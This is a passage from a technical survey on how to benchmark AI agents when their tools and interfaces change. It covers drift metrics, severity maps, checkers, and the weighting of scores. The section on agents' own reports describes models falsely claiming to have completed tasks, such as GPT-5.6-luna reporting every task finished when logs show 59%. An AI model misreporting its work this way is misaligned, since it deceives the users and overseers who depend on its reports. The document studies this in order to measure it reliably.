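Monitoring only the inputs gave no useful warning. A standard test on the work-interference answers never found a significant difference, and a check on all the inputs together never raised an alarm. A third monitor, which raised an alarm if any of the 22 inputs seemed to have shifted, did so at 14 of the 21 settings. All 14 alarms must have been false, because seeking treatment is the last variable in the causal chain and weakening its link to a cause can't alter the inputs. Lafrance and colleagues attribute the alarms to sampling noise. Designers of such a test should compute the size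 of the change from the rule they altered, because comparing the inputs will give either zero or noise.

The percentage chosen for weakening a link doesn't directly measure the size of the resulting change. Lafrance and colleagues also weakened the links behind the classifier's next four most important inputs by up to 50%, and precision stayed acceptable each time. A benchmark that called every 50% weakening "severe" would group together changes with very different consequences.

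### Measuring changes to an interface

Probability distances are hard to apply to tools and screens. A tool's description is a single text, and there is usually no distribution of descriptions to compare it with. Designers have to use other measures, each of which captures only part of a change.

The easiest way to measure a change is to count the edits. Chen and colleagues describe drift benchmarks that add, rename and retire tools and revise their parameters, all of which can be counted. But one edit can matter far more than another. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) tests systems that maintain an agent's skills, the stored procedures it reuses. Some of its test cases change text or values without breaking anything a skill relies on, and a good maintenance system should ignore them. A raw count of edits would still register those cases as drift.

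Designers can also measure how much two sets of tools overlap. The Jaccard distance is one minus the fraction of tools, out of all those in either version, that appear in both. If the airline has four tools and adds a fifth, the distance is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. If it renames one of the four instead, only three of the five names match, and the distance is 0.4, although the agent can do the same things as before. Designers can avoid this by matching tools by function, but then renaming a tool counts as no change.

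Neither measure accounts for how tools or pages connect. To include these connections, designers can represent the interface as a graph, with pages as points and links as lines, and find the smallest number of edits that turns one graph into the other. If the airline inserts a seat-selection page between its search and payment pages, the graph loses one link and gains one page and two links, for a total of four edits. Finding the smallest number of edits can take a very long time for large graphs, and the result depends on the weight given to each type of edit. A new page also adds to the total even if no task visits it.

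Designers can also replay old calls against the new version and count how many still give the right result. The table shows two of these measures for four changes, each a single edit. The assumptions are that the airline starts with four tools, that tools are matched by name, and that travel dates are spread evenly over the year.

| Change to the airline's tools | Jaccard distance between tool sets | Old booking calls that still book the right day |
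|---|---|---|
| Add a tool for holding a seat | 0.2 | 100% |
| Rename `book_flight` to `reserve_flight` | 0.4 | 0% |
| Rename the parameter `date` to `departure_date` | 0 | 0% |
| Switch the date format from day-month to month-day | 0 | 3% |

Replaying old calls detects the date switch, which the overlap of tool sets misses. But by this measure the two renamings are slightly worse than the date switch, even though an agent can recover from a renaming by reading the error message and may never notice a wrong date. Counting rejected calls separately from calls that run but give wrong results would help.

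### What a severity level means

Many designers define a few severity levels instead of measuring distance. The mild level used by Chattopadhyay and colleagues applies two kinds of edit to a tool's descriptions and two to its parameters, and adds one distractor tool. The medium level has three of each. These levels rank changes by severity but don't measure how much larger a medium change is than a mild one. In their main runs, the researchers used the mild level on the benchmark DICE-BENCH and the medium level on another, BFCL, so a difference between the two sets of results could come from the tasks, the severity, or both.

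A severity map is more precise. It is a formula that turns one number into the exact settings of a change. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, use such maps to test models that predict, for example, road traffic or the output of a wind turbine. They corrupt the sensor readings that a model receives and leave the values it has to predict unchanged. For each type of fault, a severity s between 0 and 1 sets the strength θ by the formula

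θ(s) = θ_min + s × (θ_max − θ_min),

where θ_min has no effect and θ_max is the strongest fault in the test.

For most faults, the same s also decides how many sensor channels the fault hits. With m eligible channels, the number for any s above 0 is

k(s) = 1 + ⌊s × (⌈m/2⌉ − 1)⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ⌈ ⌉ rounding up. Take random noise on a dataset with seven channels. At s = 0.5, the fault adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to two channels. At s = 1, it adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to four channels. The total variance of the added noise rises from 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 to 4 × 1 = 4, so doubling the severity makes it eight times as large.

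Combining strength and scope in one setting keeps the test simple, but it affects the scores. Windmann and colleagues checked this by fixing the share of affected channels and letting s control only the strength. They scored each model by dividing its error under the worst type of fault by its error on clean data. With a quarter of the channels affected, the average score over seven models fell on all four datasets, by 0.04 to 0.10. With half affected, it rose on all four, by 0.07 to 0.15. The models' ranking changed little, with rank correlations of at least 0.86. This suggests that rankings can stay much the same under a different severity map, but that a score such as 1.3 has no clear meaning unless the reader knows which map was used.

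Even with one map for all datasets, faults of equal severity aren't necessarily equally serious. Windmann and colleagues set the strength of three of their eight faults, including noise, relative to how much each channel normally varies. They point out that the same severity may correspond to physical faults of different sizes in different sensors.

### Why not use the drop in accuracy?

Defining the size of a change by how much it lowers accuracy is circular, even though the drop is easy to compute, applies to any kind of change and is what users care about. If "large" means "harmful to the score", agents do worse after large changes by definition, and no agent could ever prove robust to one. Ishmam and Marino's finding that agents in *TimeWarp* fail more often the further apart two versions are would be trivial if the failures defined the distance.

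The drop also depends on the system. When the airline renames `date`, an agent that rereads the tool's description may lose nothing, while one that relies on old notes may fail every booking. Judged by the drop, the same renaming would be trivial for the first agent and enormous for the second. In Windmann and colleagues' results on data from an electricity transformer, the worst type of fault raised one forecasting model's error by 6% and another's by 45%, although both faced the same set of faults at the same range of severities.

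*On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning with Concept Drift* (2022) deals with this dependence by defining "model drift" relative to a class of models. In this theory, a change in the inputs alone can't cause model drift for some flexible classes, such as decision trees, because the tree that was best before is still among the best afterward. Webb and colleagues found in their experiments that real trees trained on limited data can still be affected.

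Researchers in one study generated data with five attributes of three values each, which makes 243 possible combinations, and assigned one correct class to each combination. They then produced drift by changing the class for a chosen share of the combinations, and used that share as the drift's magnitude. At a magnitude of 0.5, about half the combinations got a new class. The researchers could therefore set the size of a change before running any of the study's 13 learning algorithms.

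Larger changes always caused a larger immediate jump in error, but the algorithms recovered very differently. Some took longer to recover from larger changes, some recovered equally fast from changes of all sizes, and one recovered much faster from a change of magnitude 1 than from changes of 0.5 or 0.75.

When the researchers changed only the mix of inputs, several tree-based algorithms ended up with lower error after larger changes. For one algorithm, the researchers compared 1,000 pairs of data streams a million steps after the change. The algorithm had lower error on the stream with a change of magnitude 0.7 in 126 pairs and on the unchanged stream in 75, and the rest were ties. The error was probably lower because the change made some rare combinations common, which gave the algorithm enough examples to learn them. Defining size by the drop in accuracy would give these changes a negative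 size, so the result makes sense only because the researchers had measured magnitude independently.

Designers should treat accuracy as the effect and plot it against the size of the change. They can also use accuracy to help describe how difficult a severity level is, by running a few fixed reference agents on every level and publishing the average drop next to the distance or the list of edits. They should call that number difficulty and leave the agents they want to rank out of the reference group. Otherwise, a new agent that handles the changes well would make them look smaller and hide its improvement.

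## Building changes that leave the tasks solvable

When an agent fails a task after a change, the designer has to know that the agent is at fault and not the benchmark. Suppose the airline retires `book_flight` and no other tool can make a booking. Every agent will then fail every booking task, and the designer will learn nothing about the agents from the drop in the drifted score. The same happens if the replacement tool has a bug or the checker still looks for the old tool. At every severity level, the designer has to show that the tasks in each changed version can still be solved and that the checker still recognizes a correct result.

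### One-off edits and linked versions

The simplest method is to copy the original environment, make one edit to the copy, run the tests and then discard it. Each copy starts from the same original, so a mistake in one can't affect the others, and the designer can trace a lower score to a single edit.

Real software changes cumulatively, though. The airline might split `book_flight` into `hold_seat` and `confirm_booking` in spring, then rename a parameter of `confirm_booking` in autumn. An agent with notes from the summer then has to learn only the parameter's new name, while an agent with notes from the previous winter has to relearn the whole procedure. To reproduce this, a benchmark's designer has to derive each version from the one before.

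*The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for linked versions. Each change must start from the current version, keep everything it doesn't explicitly remove, and update whatever depends on it. For example, if the airline adds a tool for holding seats, its database needs a place to record held seats, and its search tool has to stop offering them.

Many old releases of real software no longer run, so they can't be used as ready-made linked versions. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) worked with 123 real servers that offer tools to agents, and found that old versions of such servers often fail because of broken dependencies. They instead had a language model rewrite the current code, following 11 drift operators that add, replace, merge or delete tools or edit their parameters and descriptions.

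Liu and colleagues had a language model rate each task's solvability, kept tasks that scored at least 9 out of 10, and then reviewed trial runs. The ratings were for the original tools, and a task that passed may become impossible once an operator deletes or replaces a tool, so designers need to repeat the check on every version. Otherwise they can't tell how much of a decline, such as GPT-5.4's 13.7% drop in this benchmark, is due to the agent. Deletions probably did little damage here, because the researchers found that removing redundant tools or parameters hardly affected the scores.

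### How ProEvolve builds a new version

ProEvolve, the framework that Li and colleagues built on their three conditions, represents the environment as a graph. The points are pieces of data, such as a reservation number or a flight's status, and the links are relations between them or tools that lead from one to another. If a tool takes a reservation number and returns flight numbers, the graph links the two. The software can then look for a path from a reservation number to a flight's status to test whether an agent could still get from one to the other.

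The researchers applied the framework to an online shop with 51 tools and an airline with 21. Each run makes three changes in a fixed order:

1. *Completion* adds a capability. In one run, the airline lets customers pay for upgrades with miles. This requires new records for balances, transactions and exchange rates, along with tools to check a balance and redeem the miles.
2. *Saturation* adds shortcuts. Finding the status of every flight in a reservation used to take several lookups, and a new tool does it in one call.
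3. *Deprecation* removes tools or data. The airline retires its search for direct flights, but an agent can still run the general one-way search and filter the results.

Claude Opus 4.5 proposes each change, edits the graph and writes the code. The software first checks that every new tool in the graph is reachable and that nothing refers to a missing part. It then compiles the code, resolves the imports and runs unit tests, which are small automatic tests of individual tools. If the code fails to compile or fails a test, Claude Opus 4.5 gets up to three attempts to repair it. Finally, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rates whether the code makes the intended change.

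A version with a serious bug can't serve as the starting point for the next one, because the bug would carry over. In one version the coding model used a time function without importing it, which broke 36 tests. The researchers found serious bugs in 6 of the 150 changed versions of the shop and 2 of the 15 changed versions of the airline. Both airline cases came from the removal step, which produced only five versions, so removing things cleanly may be harder than adding them.

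The table shows the share of conversation steps that each of five models from 2025 completed in the shop.

| Model | Original shop | After additions | After shortcuts | After removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 65% | 77% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 46% | 62% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 52% | 49% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 63% | 46% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 57% | 54% | 45% |

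After the removals, GPT-5 made 20.6 tool calls per task on average, up from 8.1 in the original shop. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to repeated calls to tools that no longer worked.

Claude Opus 4.5 built the versions, wrote the tasks, played the customer and judged whether each step was complete, and was also one of the agents tested. It didn't lead in any version, so there is no obvious sign of favoritism, but using a different model as the judge would have been safer.

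### Steps that no agent could complete

Working code doesn't guarantee that the tasks are possible. A ProEvolve task is a conversation of 5 to 10 steps with the simulated customer. When Li and colleagues sorted a sample of Claude Opus 4.5's failures by cause, roughly 20% to 25% occurred at steps that required something no tool could do, such as starting a live chat. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave none of 200 sampled tasks a failing mark for feasibility. A language model's rating is therefore weak evidence that a task is solvable.

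The researchers note that impossible steps made up about the same share of failures in every version, and conclude that this reflects the limits of the benchmark rather than the changes. But if the share stays the same while failures increase, the number of impossible steps also increases. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 51% of steps in the original shop and 63% after the removals. If the sample is representative, impossible steps made up 10% to 13% of all steps at first and 13% to 16% later, so two or three points of the 12-point increase in failures would be due to the benchmark.

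An impossible step can also block the steps after it, because the simulated customer moves on only when the current step is complete. If the third step of an eight-step task is impossible, no agent can score more than 25% on that task.

### New tasks in every version

ProEvolve draws new tasks from each new graph, so its comparisons between versions don't isolate the effect of a change on the agent, although Li and colleagues call them counterfactual in that sense. GPT-5's rise from 56% to 77% may mean that shortcuts help, or that the tasks in that version were easier. The researchers use equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks, but they define difficulty mainly by the number of steps and the mix of reading and writing operations, which is only a rough guide.

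The researchers compare every version with the original shop, which adds to the problem because the version after the removals also contains the earlier additions and shortcuts. After the removals, GPT-5 scored 11 points lower than in the original shop but 32 points lower than in the version just before. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3 points higher than in the original shop but 9 points lower than in the version just before.

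The paper has no error bars, which the researchers justify by noting that they ran every model at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely next word. This limits randomness in the answers but does not affect the chance variation in which tasks were drawn.

Another experiment in the same paper hints at how large the noise is. The researchers gave the agents records of their work in earlier versions of the shop, either raw or as summaries. The original shop has no earlier version, so by their description the records there should have been empty and the scores should have matched those without records. But DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 53% of steps in the original shop without records and 68% with raw ones, and Qwen3-235B completed 59% without records and 41% with summaries. If these gaps are noise, then of the 15 differences from the original shop, only GPT-5's gain after the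 shortcuts and Qwen3-235B's loss after the removals are larger than the noise.

ProEvolve could fix much of this by rerunning the original tasks in every version where they are still possible. New tasks, scored separately, would still be useful for testing new capabilities.

### Why the tool sets look almost disjoint

Li and colleagues report an average Jaccard distance of 0.976 between the tool sets of the shop's versions, where 1 means two sets share no tools. This is odd for linked versions, which are supposed to keep most of their tools.

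The paper describes the calculation in two ways. In one, the calculation covers all 200 versions of the shop, four from each of 50 runs. But every run starts from the same original, so 50 of the 200 tool sets are identical. Pairs of identical sets have a distance of 0, which alone would keep the average below 0.94.

The other account is that the calculation compares the 50 runs after their first change. By then each run had added 10.8 tools on average to the original 51. Even if no two runs ever added the same tool, a typical pair would have 51 tools in common out of 72.6, for a distance of

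1 − 51/72.6 ≈ 0.30.

One figure caption puts the number of original tools at 23 instead of 51, but that would raise the limit only to 0.48.

The researchers therefore seem to have left out the original tools and compared only the ones that each run added. On this reading, 0.976 means that different runs rarely added the same tools, which is a good sign for variety and is consistent with the claim that each version keeps what came before. The figure doesn't measure the size of a single change. Adding 10.8 tools to 51 gives a distance of 10.8/61.8, or about 0.17, between the original shop and the next version.

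### Fixed tasks in six versions

*Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of new tasks by changing only the tools. It has 1,588 tasks in 42 service areas, such as booking artists or monitoring livestock, with 397 reserved for testing. Each task has the same customer request and required result in all six versions.

A language model proposes three kinds of change. It can rename a tool or alter its parameters, split one tool into several, or merge several into one. It may merge tools only if an existing task uses them one after the other, which prevents combinations that nobody would need. The researchers run each proposal in the simulated service. They keep it only if, given equivalent inputs, the new tools make the same relevant database changes and return the outputs that later steps need.

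The old tools sometimes stay available alongside the new ones and sometimes disappear. Each new version adds 110 to 196 tools and retires 120 to 200, while the total stays between 799 and 892. If modified tools keep their names, the Jaccard distance between consecutive versions is 0.27 to 0.38.

Retiring tools could make a task impossible, so Qiao and colleagues record which original tools each new one replaces. Before accepting a version, the software uses these records to check that every original function is still available. Suppose the airline has split `book_flight` into `hold_seat` and `confirm_booking`, then renamed `hold_seat` to `reserve_seat`. The software can trace `book_flight` to `reserve_seat` and `confirm_booking`, and it would reject a version that retired `reserve_seat` without a replacement.

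This rule excludes one kind of realistic change. Companies sometimes stop offering a service, and the agent should then tell the customer. ProEvolve includes a case where the shop's cart is down for maintenance, and the agent should explain this and suggest what the customer can do in the meantime. A designer can include impossible requests as long as the checker counts a clear refusal as correct and a false claim of success as a failure.

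### Finding the shortest path

When old and new tools overlap, there may be several correct ways to complete a task. Qiao and colleagues find the one with the fewest calls by dynamic programming, a method that builds the best solution from the best solutions to smaller parts. Suppose a task originally took n calls in a fixed order. Let c(j, i) be the smallest number of calls with which a single set of current tools can replace original calls j + 1 to i, and let best(i) be the smallest number that covers the first i original calls. Then best(0) = 0 and

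best(i) = the minimum of best(j) + c(j, i) over all j < i.

The answer for the whole task is best(n). For example, a customer's request might at first require three calls, to search for a flight, book it and choose a seat. If the second version merges booking and seat choice, the shortest path falls to two calls. If the third version then splits the search into two tools and retires the old one, the shortest path returns to three.

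The researchers run each path in the simulated service and keep only those that produce the required result. A successful run is much stronger evidence than a rating because it shows that the current tools can complete the task. The researchers also find the lowest-cost path, using costs from 1 to 10 that a language model assigned to the tools.

Agents don't have to follow the reference path, but their efficiency is measured against it. An agent that fails a task scores 0. An agent that succeeds scores W/A, capped at 1, where W is the number of calls in the shortest path and A is the number the agent makes. An agent that still uses the three original tools after the merger succeeds, but it makes three calls when two would be enough, so it scores 2/3.

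Two measures of adaptation apply this score to particular groups of tasks. The improvement discovery rate is the average over tasks whose shortest path has become shorter since the previous version. The degradation adaptation rate is the average over tasks whose shortest path has become longer. (The researchers also compute both with costs instead of calls.)

Both rates measure less than their names suggest. They measure how well an agent does on these tasks after the change, without comparing that to how it did before. An agent that only became better at talking to customers would improve on both rates, even if it noticed none of the new tools. A direct measure of discovery would count how often the agent switches to the shorter path on tasks it completes in both versions.

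The groups may also be very small. In the third version, agents that used either of two methods for learning from experience had a degradation adaptation rate of 0, while the same model without such a method had a rate of 11.11%. This is one in nine, so the whole difference could come from one success among nine tasks.

### Who is to blame for the failures?

OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had the highest success rate in Δτ-Bench, at 42.3%. Gemini 3.6 Flash followed with 41.7%, and GPT-5.5 without Codex reached 31.7%. On the tasks that Codex completed, its efficiency averaged 64%.

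Without a baseline score for each agent, these rates don't show how much of the failure is due to the changes.

Low scores may also mean that some tasks are still unsolvable in practice. To investigate the failures, Qiao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 increasing amounts of help. Its success rose when they limited its choice to the relevant, current tools, but telling it the correct order of calls did not help further. They conclude that the remaining difficulty lies in using the tools correctly. The simulated customer could be another cause. The benchmark's replays fill in every value automatically, but an agent has to obtain many of them in conversation. If the customer never gives the passenger's ID, the replay will succeed and every agent will fail. The researchers also shorten or distort some tool descriptions to imitate poor documentation, so an agent may be unable to recognize a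 tool that the reference path requires.

*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) also tests the conversation. An agent talks to the simulated user and receives the correct tool calls as hints, in random order and with some arguments missing. If the agent succeeds, the user must have supplied enough information to fill the gaps. If it fails, the task may be impossible or the agent may be too weak, so a person should check the task. Running this trial on every changed version would take more computing than a replay, but it could detect the kind of impossible step that ProEvolve's ratings missed.

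### Checking results instead of calls

Chattopadhyay and colleagues rewrite the stored call after a renaming, and the same method works when one tool is split into two. One stored call becomes two, and records of which tool replaced which can be used to translate it. But if the old and new tools both remain available, several sequences of calls are correct, and a checker that accepts only one will fail agents that completed the task another way.

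Qiao and colleagues therefore compare the database before and after the task. They count the task as a success if the agent made all the required changes, however it made them. Extra changes don't count against it, even harmful ones. For example, if the airline has switched its date format, an agent asked to book a seat for 3 April might book 4 March by mistake, notice, book the right day as well and never cancel the first ticket. It would pass even though the customer paid for two flights.

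The table compares four ways of checking this booking after the airline has also replaced `book_flight` with two new tools.

| What the agent does | Compare with the old stored call | Look for the required booking | Allow no other changes | Trust the agent's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books 3 April with the new tools | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Books 4 March and 3 April, and keeps both | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
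| Books 4 March, cancels it, then books 3 April | Fail | Pass | Fail if a record of the cancellation remains | Pass |
| Books only 4 March and reports success | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

None of the four is right in every row. A good compromise is to require the booking for 3 April and forbid any other active booking, while ignoring records that don't matter to the customer. Designers have to write such conditions for each task, but the conditions stay valid when the tools change.

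### Inputs that reveal the change

A checker also needs inputs that exercise the change. In Chen and colleagues' study of program repairs, which covered upgrades to Python, Node.js and SQLite, one such input cut the share of accepted wrong programs from 41% to 6.5%.

The main test limited each repair to a choice among prepared code fragments, so Chen and colleagues could run every possible repair for the 52 affected tasks in their test set, including repairs that no model chose. They used hidden inputs to determine which programs were correct. Adding an edge case based on the release notes to the check didn't make it unfair, since the check rejected 1% of the correct programs with or without that input.

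The 41% depends on which wrong programs are in the pool, so it is not a general error rate for such checks. With a larger set of fragments, 27.8% of wrong programs passed on typical inputs, and adding the edge case reduced this to 4.5%. The researchers then added fragments that matched the old output on all typical inputs. Of the wrong programs built with these, 16.8% still passed with the edge case included.

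Some of the programs that slipped through contained a number that was slightly off. In the airline example, where the refund window shrinks from 24 hours to 12, a request made 18 hours after purchase tests whether a tool still uses the old window. But if the programmer mistakenly sets the new window to 15 hours, the tool will correctly refuse that request and wrongly approve one made after 14 hours. Designers should therefore test just before and just after the new limit, as well as between the two limits.

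A language model can do some of the considerable work of writing such inputs for hundreds of changes. GPT-5.6-luna was given the release notes and requirements, but not the programs or hidden inputs, and wrote up to three inputs per task. Adding them reduced the accepted share to 7.0%. When the researchers used only the inputs for which the model marked the old output as still applying, the share rose to 15.7%, because the model had wrongly excluded many of the inputs that revealed the change.

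The expected outputs came from running the old program on the old software. Designers can use the same approach for interface drift, where the right result stays the same. It would fail for strict concept drift such as the new refund rule, because the old system would approve a refund that the new rule forbids.

Checkers may also accept wrong answers from some models more often than from others. In another test, models wrote whole programs instead of choosing fragments. With the edge case added, the share of wrong programs that the checker accepted fell from 52% to 11% for the small model gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71% to 48% for GPT-5.6-luna. The GPT-5.6-luna figures are based on only 23 wrong programs. Still, if stronger models make fewer but subtler mistakes, a weak checker will exaggerate their lead.

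Chen and colleagues also included seven tasks for which no repair could meet the requirements, so the right decision was to release nothing. Like the closed shopping cart, these tasks are fair because the researchers confirmed in advance that no solution existed and scored them accordingly.

### When the agent says it has finished

An agent's own report is the easiest outcome to record but the least reliable. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a log of events on six mock websites, including one for train tickets and one for hotels. These events include choosing a date and adding an item to the basket. Each task lists the events it requires, with details such as the exact date, and the checker looks for them in the log.

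This method suits interface drift because the designers can swap a control without changing the checker. The train site can show a pop-up calendar, a browser's standard date field or a box for typing the date, and all three record the same event. Of the benchmark's 152 tasks, 87 are such variants, and 82 of those change exactly one control or the color theme. Before each run, the software also moves any past dates in the request and the conditions forward by the same number of days, because booking sites don't accept them.

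An event log records steps by the agent that a database comparison can miss, but the checker ignores the order of these events. It uses the last value for quantities and accepts any matching event for most other details, so an agent that picked the right date and then changed it to a wrong one could pass. Checking the final booking as well would prevent this. Emelyanov and colleagues haven't published separate scores for the original tasks and their variants, so their results don't yet show how much a different calendar affects an agent.

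Their results do show how far reports can diverge from the log. In OpenManus, one of several software frameworks that connect a model to a browser, GPT-5.6-luna reported finishing every task, but it had finished 59% according to the log. In another framework, OpenHands, the same model reported finishing 64% and the log showed 63%. Gemini 3.8 Flash reported finishing fewer tasks in OpenHands (46%) than it had completed (57%).

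Because the gap depends on both the model and the framework, designers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. In a drift test, relying on agents' own reports could completely hide the effect of a change. An agent that always reports success would score 100% before and after the change, even if the change made it fail every task.

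## Choosing how much change to sample

A benchmark with several severity levels produces several success rates, and most readers want a single number. That number is a weighted average. Let a(m) be an agent's success rate on changes of size m, and let q(m) be the share of the score that comes from changes of that size. The drifted score is then

score = Σ q(m) × a(m),

where the sum runs over all sizes and the shares add up to 1. Together, the shares form the drift distribution, the probabilities with which a benchmark draws each kind and size of change. The success rates depend on the agent, but the designer chooses the shares.

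Reliability engineers use the same formula for ordinary software, and they call the weights an operational profile, meaning how often each kind of demand occurs in use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) uses an old study of IBM software to explain why the weights matter. About a third of the faults in that study each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, compared with 0.2 for fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

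### How the weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose the airline tests two booking agents on small, medium and large updates to its tools. The table gives their success rates and two possible scores.

| | Small | Medium | Large | Score with equal weights | Score with weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Agent B | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

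B wins with equal weights, and A wins by ten points with the other weights. If medium updates stay at 15% of the total, A leads as long as large updates make up less than about 27%. If designers publish all three success rates, readers can apply their own weights, which they can't do with only the average.

The weights matter most for an agent whose success varies a lot with size. A's score differs by 25 points between the two columns and B's by nine. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast from varying the mix of two sets of reading questions. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 90.9% on one set and 55.2% on the other. Raising the harder set's share of the mix from 20% to 80% would lower GPT-4o's average from 84% to 62%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about equally well on both sets, so the mix made little difference.

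Some apparent reversals in model rankings are only noise. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) compared GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on tasks that included booking flights. Gemini led by 1.9 points on the original requests, and GPT-4o led by 0.6 points on the most heavily reworded ones. Each model had 160 runs at each level, so GPT-4o's lead was a difference of one run.

### Six ways to set the weights

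Designers set the weights in several ways, and each answers a different question about the agent.

| Choice of weights | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| One fixed level | How well does the agent handle changes of this size? |
| Even grid | How well does it do on average if every tested size counts equally? |
| Random draws | How likely is it to succeed after the next change, if changes follow a stated distribution? |
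| Shares of past updates | How likely is it to succeed after this system's next update, if updates continue as before? |
| Sequence of small steps | Does it keep working as changes accumulate? |
| Search for the worst case | How badly can a permitted change hurt it? |

Testing at **one fixed level** of change needs the fewest runs, but the result may not hold at any other level. In the example, A would lead by 15 points in a test with only small updates, but B would lead by 30 in a test with only large ones.

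*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) gave equal weight to light, medium and heavy changes. It tested seven models on calls to 16 simulated tools and altered the tool's interface, the user's request, the tool's output or the conditions in which the tool ran. Average success was 0.979 without any change, 0.869 with light changes, 0.724 with medium changes and 0.491 with heavy changes. The average across the three levels of change is 0.69 with equal weights, but would be 0.83 if light, medium and heavy changes had weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05.

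The models' ranking also depends on the level of change. GPT-5.4 mini came third of seven on the overall score but fifth on heavy changes alone, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from sixth to fourth.

"Equal weights" can mean different things. Zheng and colleagues divided their four families of change into 14 subtypes. The average is 0.71 when every family counts equally but 0.69 when every run does, because two of the families, including the hardest, have four subtypes and the others have three.

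An even grid also gives a lot of weight to the heaviest level, where tasks are most likely to be impossible. In one subtype, the tool's output lacked some of the evidence needed for the answer. A human checker could recover at least part of the answer in all 20 light cases inspected but in only 7 of 20 heavy ones, and the seven models together solved one of the 48 heavy cases. Designers should remove impossible tasks before averaging, or a third of the score for that subtype will carry little information about the models.

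Gupta combined two scales in one grid, one for rewording the request and one for faults such as timeouts. The score is the volume under the surface of success rates, which amounts to an average that weights every point in the range equally, so the limits of the range are part of the weighting. Gupta's formula runs from 0 to 1 on both scales, but the experiments stopped at 0.2, so the published volumes can't cover that full range. The range also starts at zero, so success on unchanged tasks raises the score. Leaving those tasks out would keep the score under drift separate from the baseline.

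When there are too many possible changes to list, designers can draw them at random from a stated distribution. The unweighted average of the results then estimates the score, because common changes appear more often in the sample. Rare changes may not appear at all. If large updates have a probability of 5%, a test with 50 draws has an 8% chance of containing none. Designers should give every agent the same draws, so that no agent gets an easier test by luck.

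The harder problem is to decide which distribution to state. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, point out that the true distribution of disturbances is rarely known, and that the usual bell-shaped or uniform ones are only illustrations. They work with image classifiers and compare three measures:

1. the average success rate under one stated distribution;
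2. the lowest average under any distribution in a permitted set;
3. success under the worst single disturbance.

They prove that the second measure is never higher than the first and never lower than the third. The second measure is useful if the airline's staff can say only that large updates make up between 5% and 30% of the total. With medium updates fixed at 15%, A's score could range from 0.82 down to 0.645, and B's from 0.72 down to 0.66. A cautious airline would choose B because its lowest score is slightly higher, even though A wins under the most optimistic assumption.

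**Shares of past updates.** An airline with good records can count its past updates of each kind and use their shares as weights. This is harder for a general benchmark. Liu and colleagues took their drift operators from the version histories of real tool servers, but a language model chose which operator to apply to each server, so its choices determined how often each kind of change appeared.

Designers also have to decide whether to count updates or bookings. Suppose 100 past updates included 80 small, 15 medium and 5 large ones. Those shares are suitable weights for estimating how well an agent will handle the next update. But the airline may care more about how many bookings fail before its staff adjust the agent. If that takes one day after a small update, two after a medium one and ten after a large one, and the number of bookings is the same every day, the weights become 80, 30 and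 50 out of 160, or 0.50, 0.19 and 0.31. A then scores 0.625 and B scores 0.653, so B now ranks above A on the same records.

Designers can link versions in **a sequence of small steps**. Liu and colleagues applied one operator per round and tested the agents on the original servers, after three rounds and after five. GPT-5.4 had the highest task-completion score on the original servers, with 7.23 out of 10 against 7.15 for Claude Opus 4.6. That lead was smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations, so the two were probably about equal at first. After five rounds, GPT-5.4 scored 6.24 and Claude scored 6.77.

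A sequence can also separate the effect of constant change from the effect of larger change. *RDumb* (2023) introduces CCC, a benchmark for image classifiers that adapt while in use. CCC blends one kind of image corruption into the next, changing the severity of one of them by 0.25 at each step. The designers pick the change that keeps baseline accuracy closest to a target of 34%, 17% or 2%. Difficulty stays roughly constant while the type of corruption keeps changing, so a steady decline in a classifier's accuracy is probably due to its adaptation method. *RDumb++* (2026) uses CCC streams of a million images each, partly to reveal methods that collapse late.

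Designers can search for the worst case by trying many permitted changes to each task and keeping the one that lowers the agent's performance most. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (2021) recommends reporting worst-case results alongside average ones even when an attack is unlikely, because the search may reveal weaknesses that random changes miss.

Such a search can produce a score that is too high if it misses the most harmful change, or too low by chance. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time whatever the change, and the designers try ten changes once on each task. The agent will pass all ten on only about 35% of tasks (0.9¹⁰), so its "worst-case success" will look like 35% rather than 90%. Designers can correct this low score by running the agent again on the change they picked and counting only the new runs. They should also spend the same effort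 searching for each agent's weaknesses, because a longer search usually produces a lower score.

### Dividing the runs among the sizes

A change's weight in the score doesn't have to match its share of the test runs. A designer can test large changes often, to learn more about them, and still give them little weight in the average. Zhao describes a general version of this method, called importance sampling, in which testers run failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use and then reweight the results.

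Suppose the airline can afford 300 runs of agent A and has settled on weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. If n(m) is the number of runs at size m, and the runs are independent, the standard error of the weighted average, a measure of its likely chance error, is

√( Σ q(m)² × a(m) × (1 − a(m)) / n(m) ).

The table compares three ways of dividing the runs.

| Runs at small, medium and large sizes | Standard error of A's average | Standard error of A's success rate at large changes |
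|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
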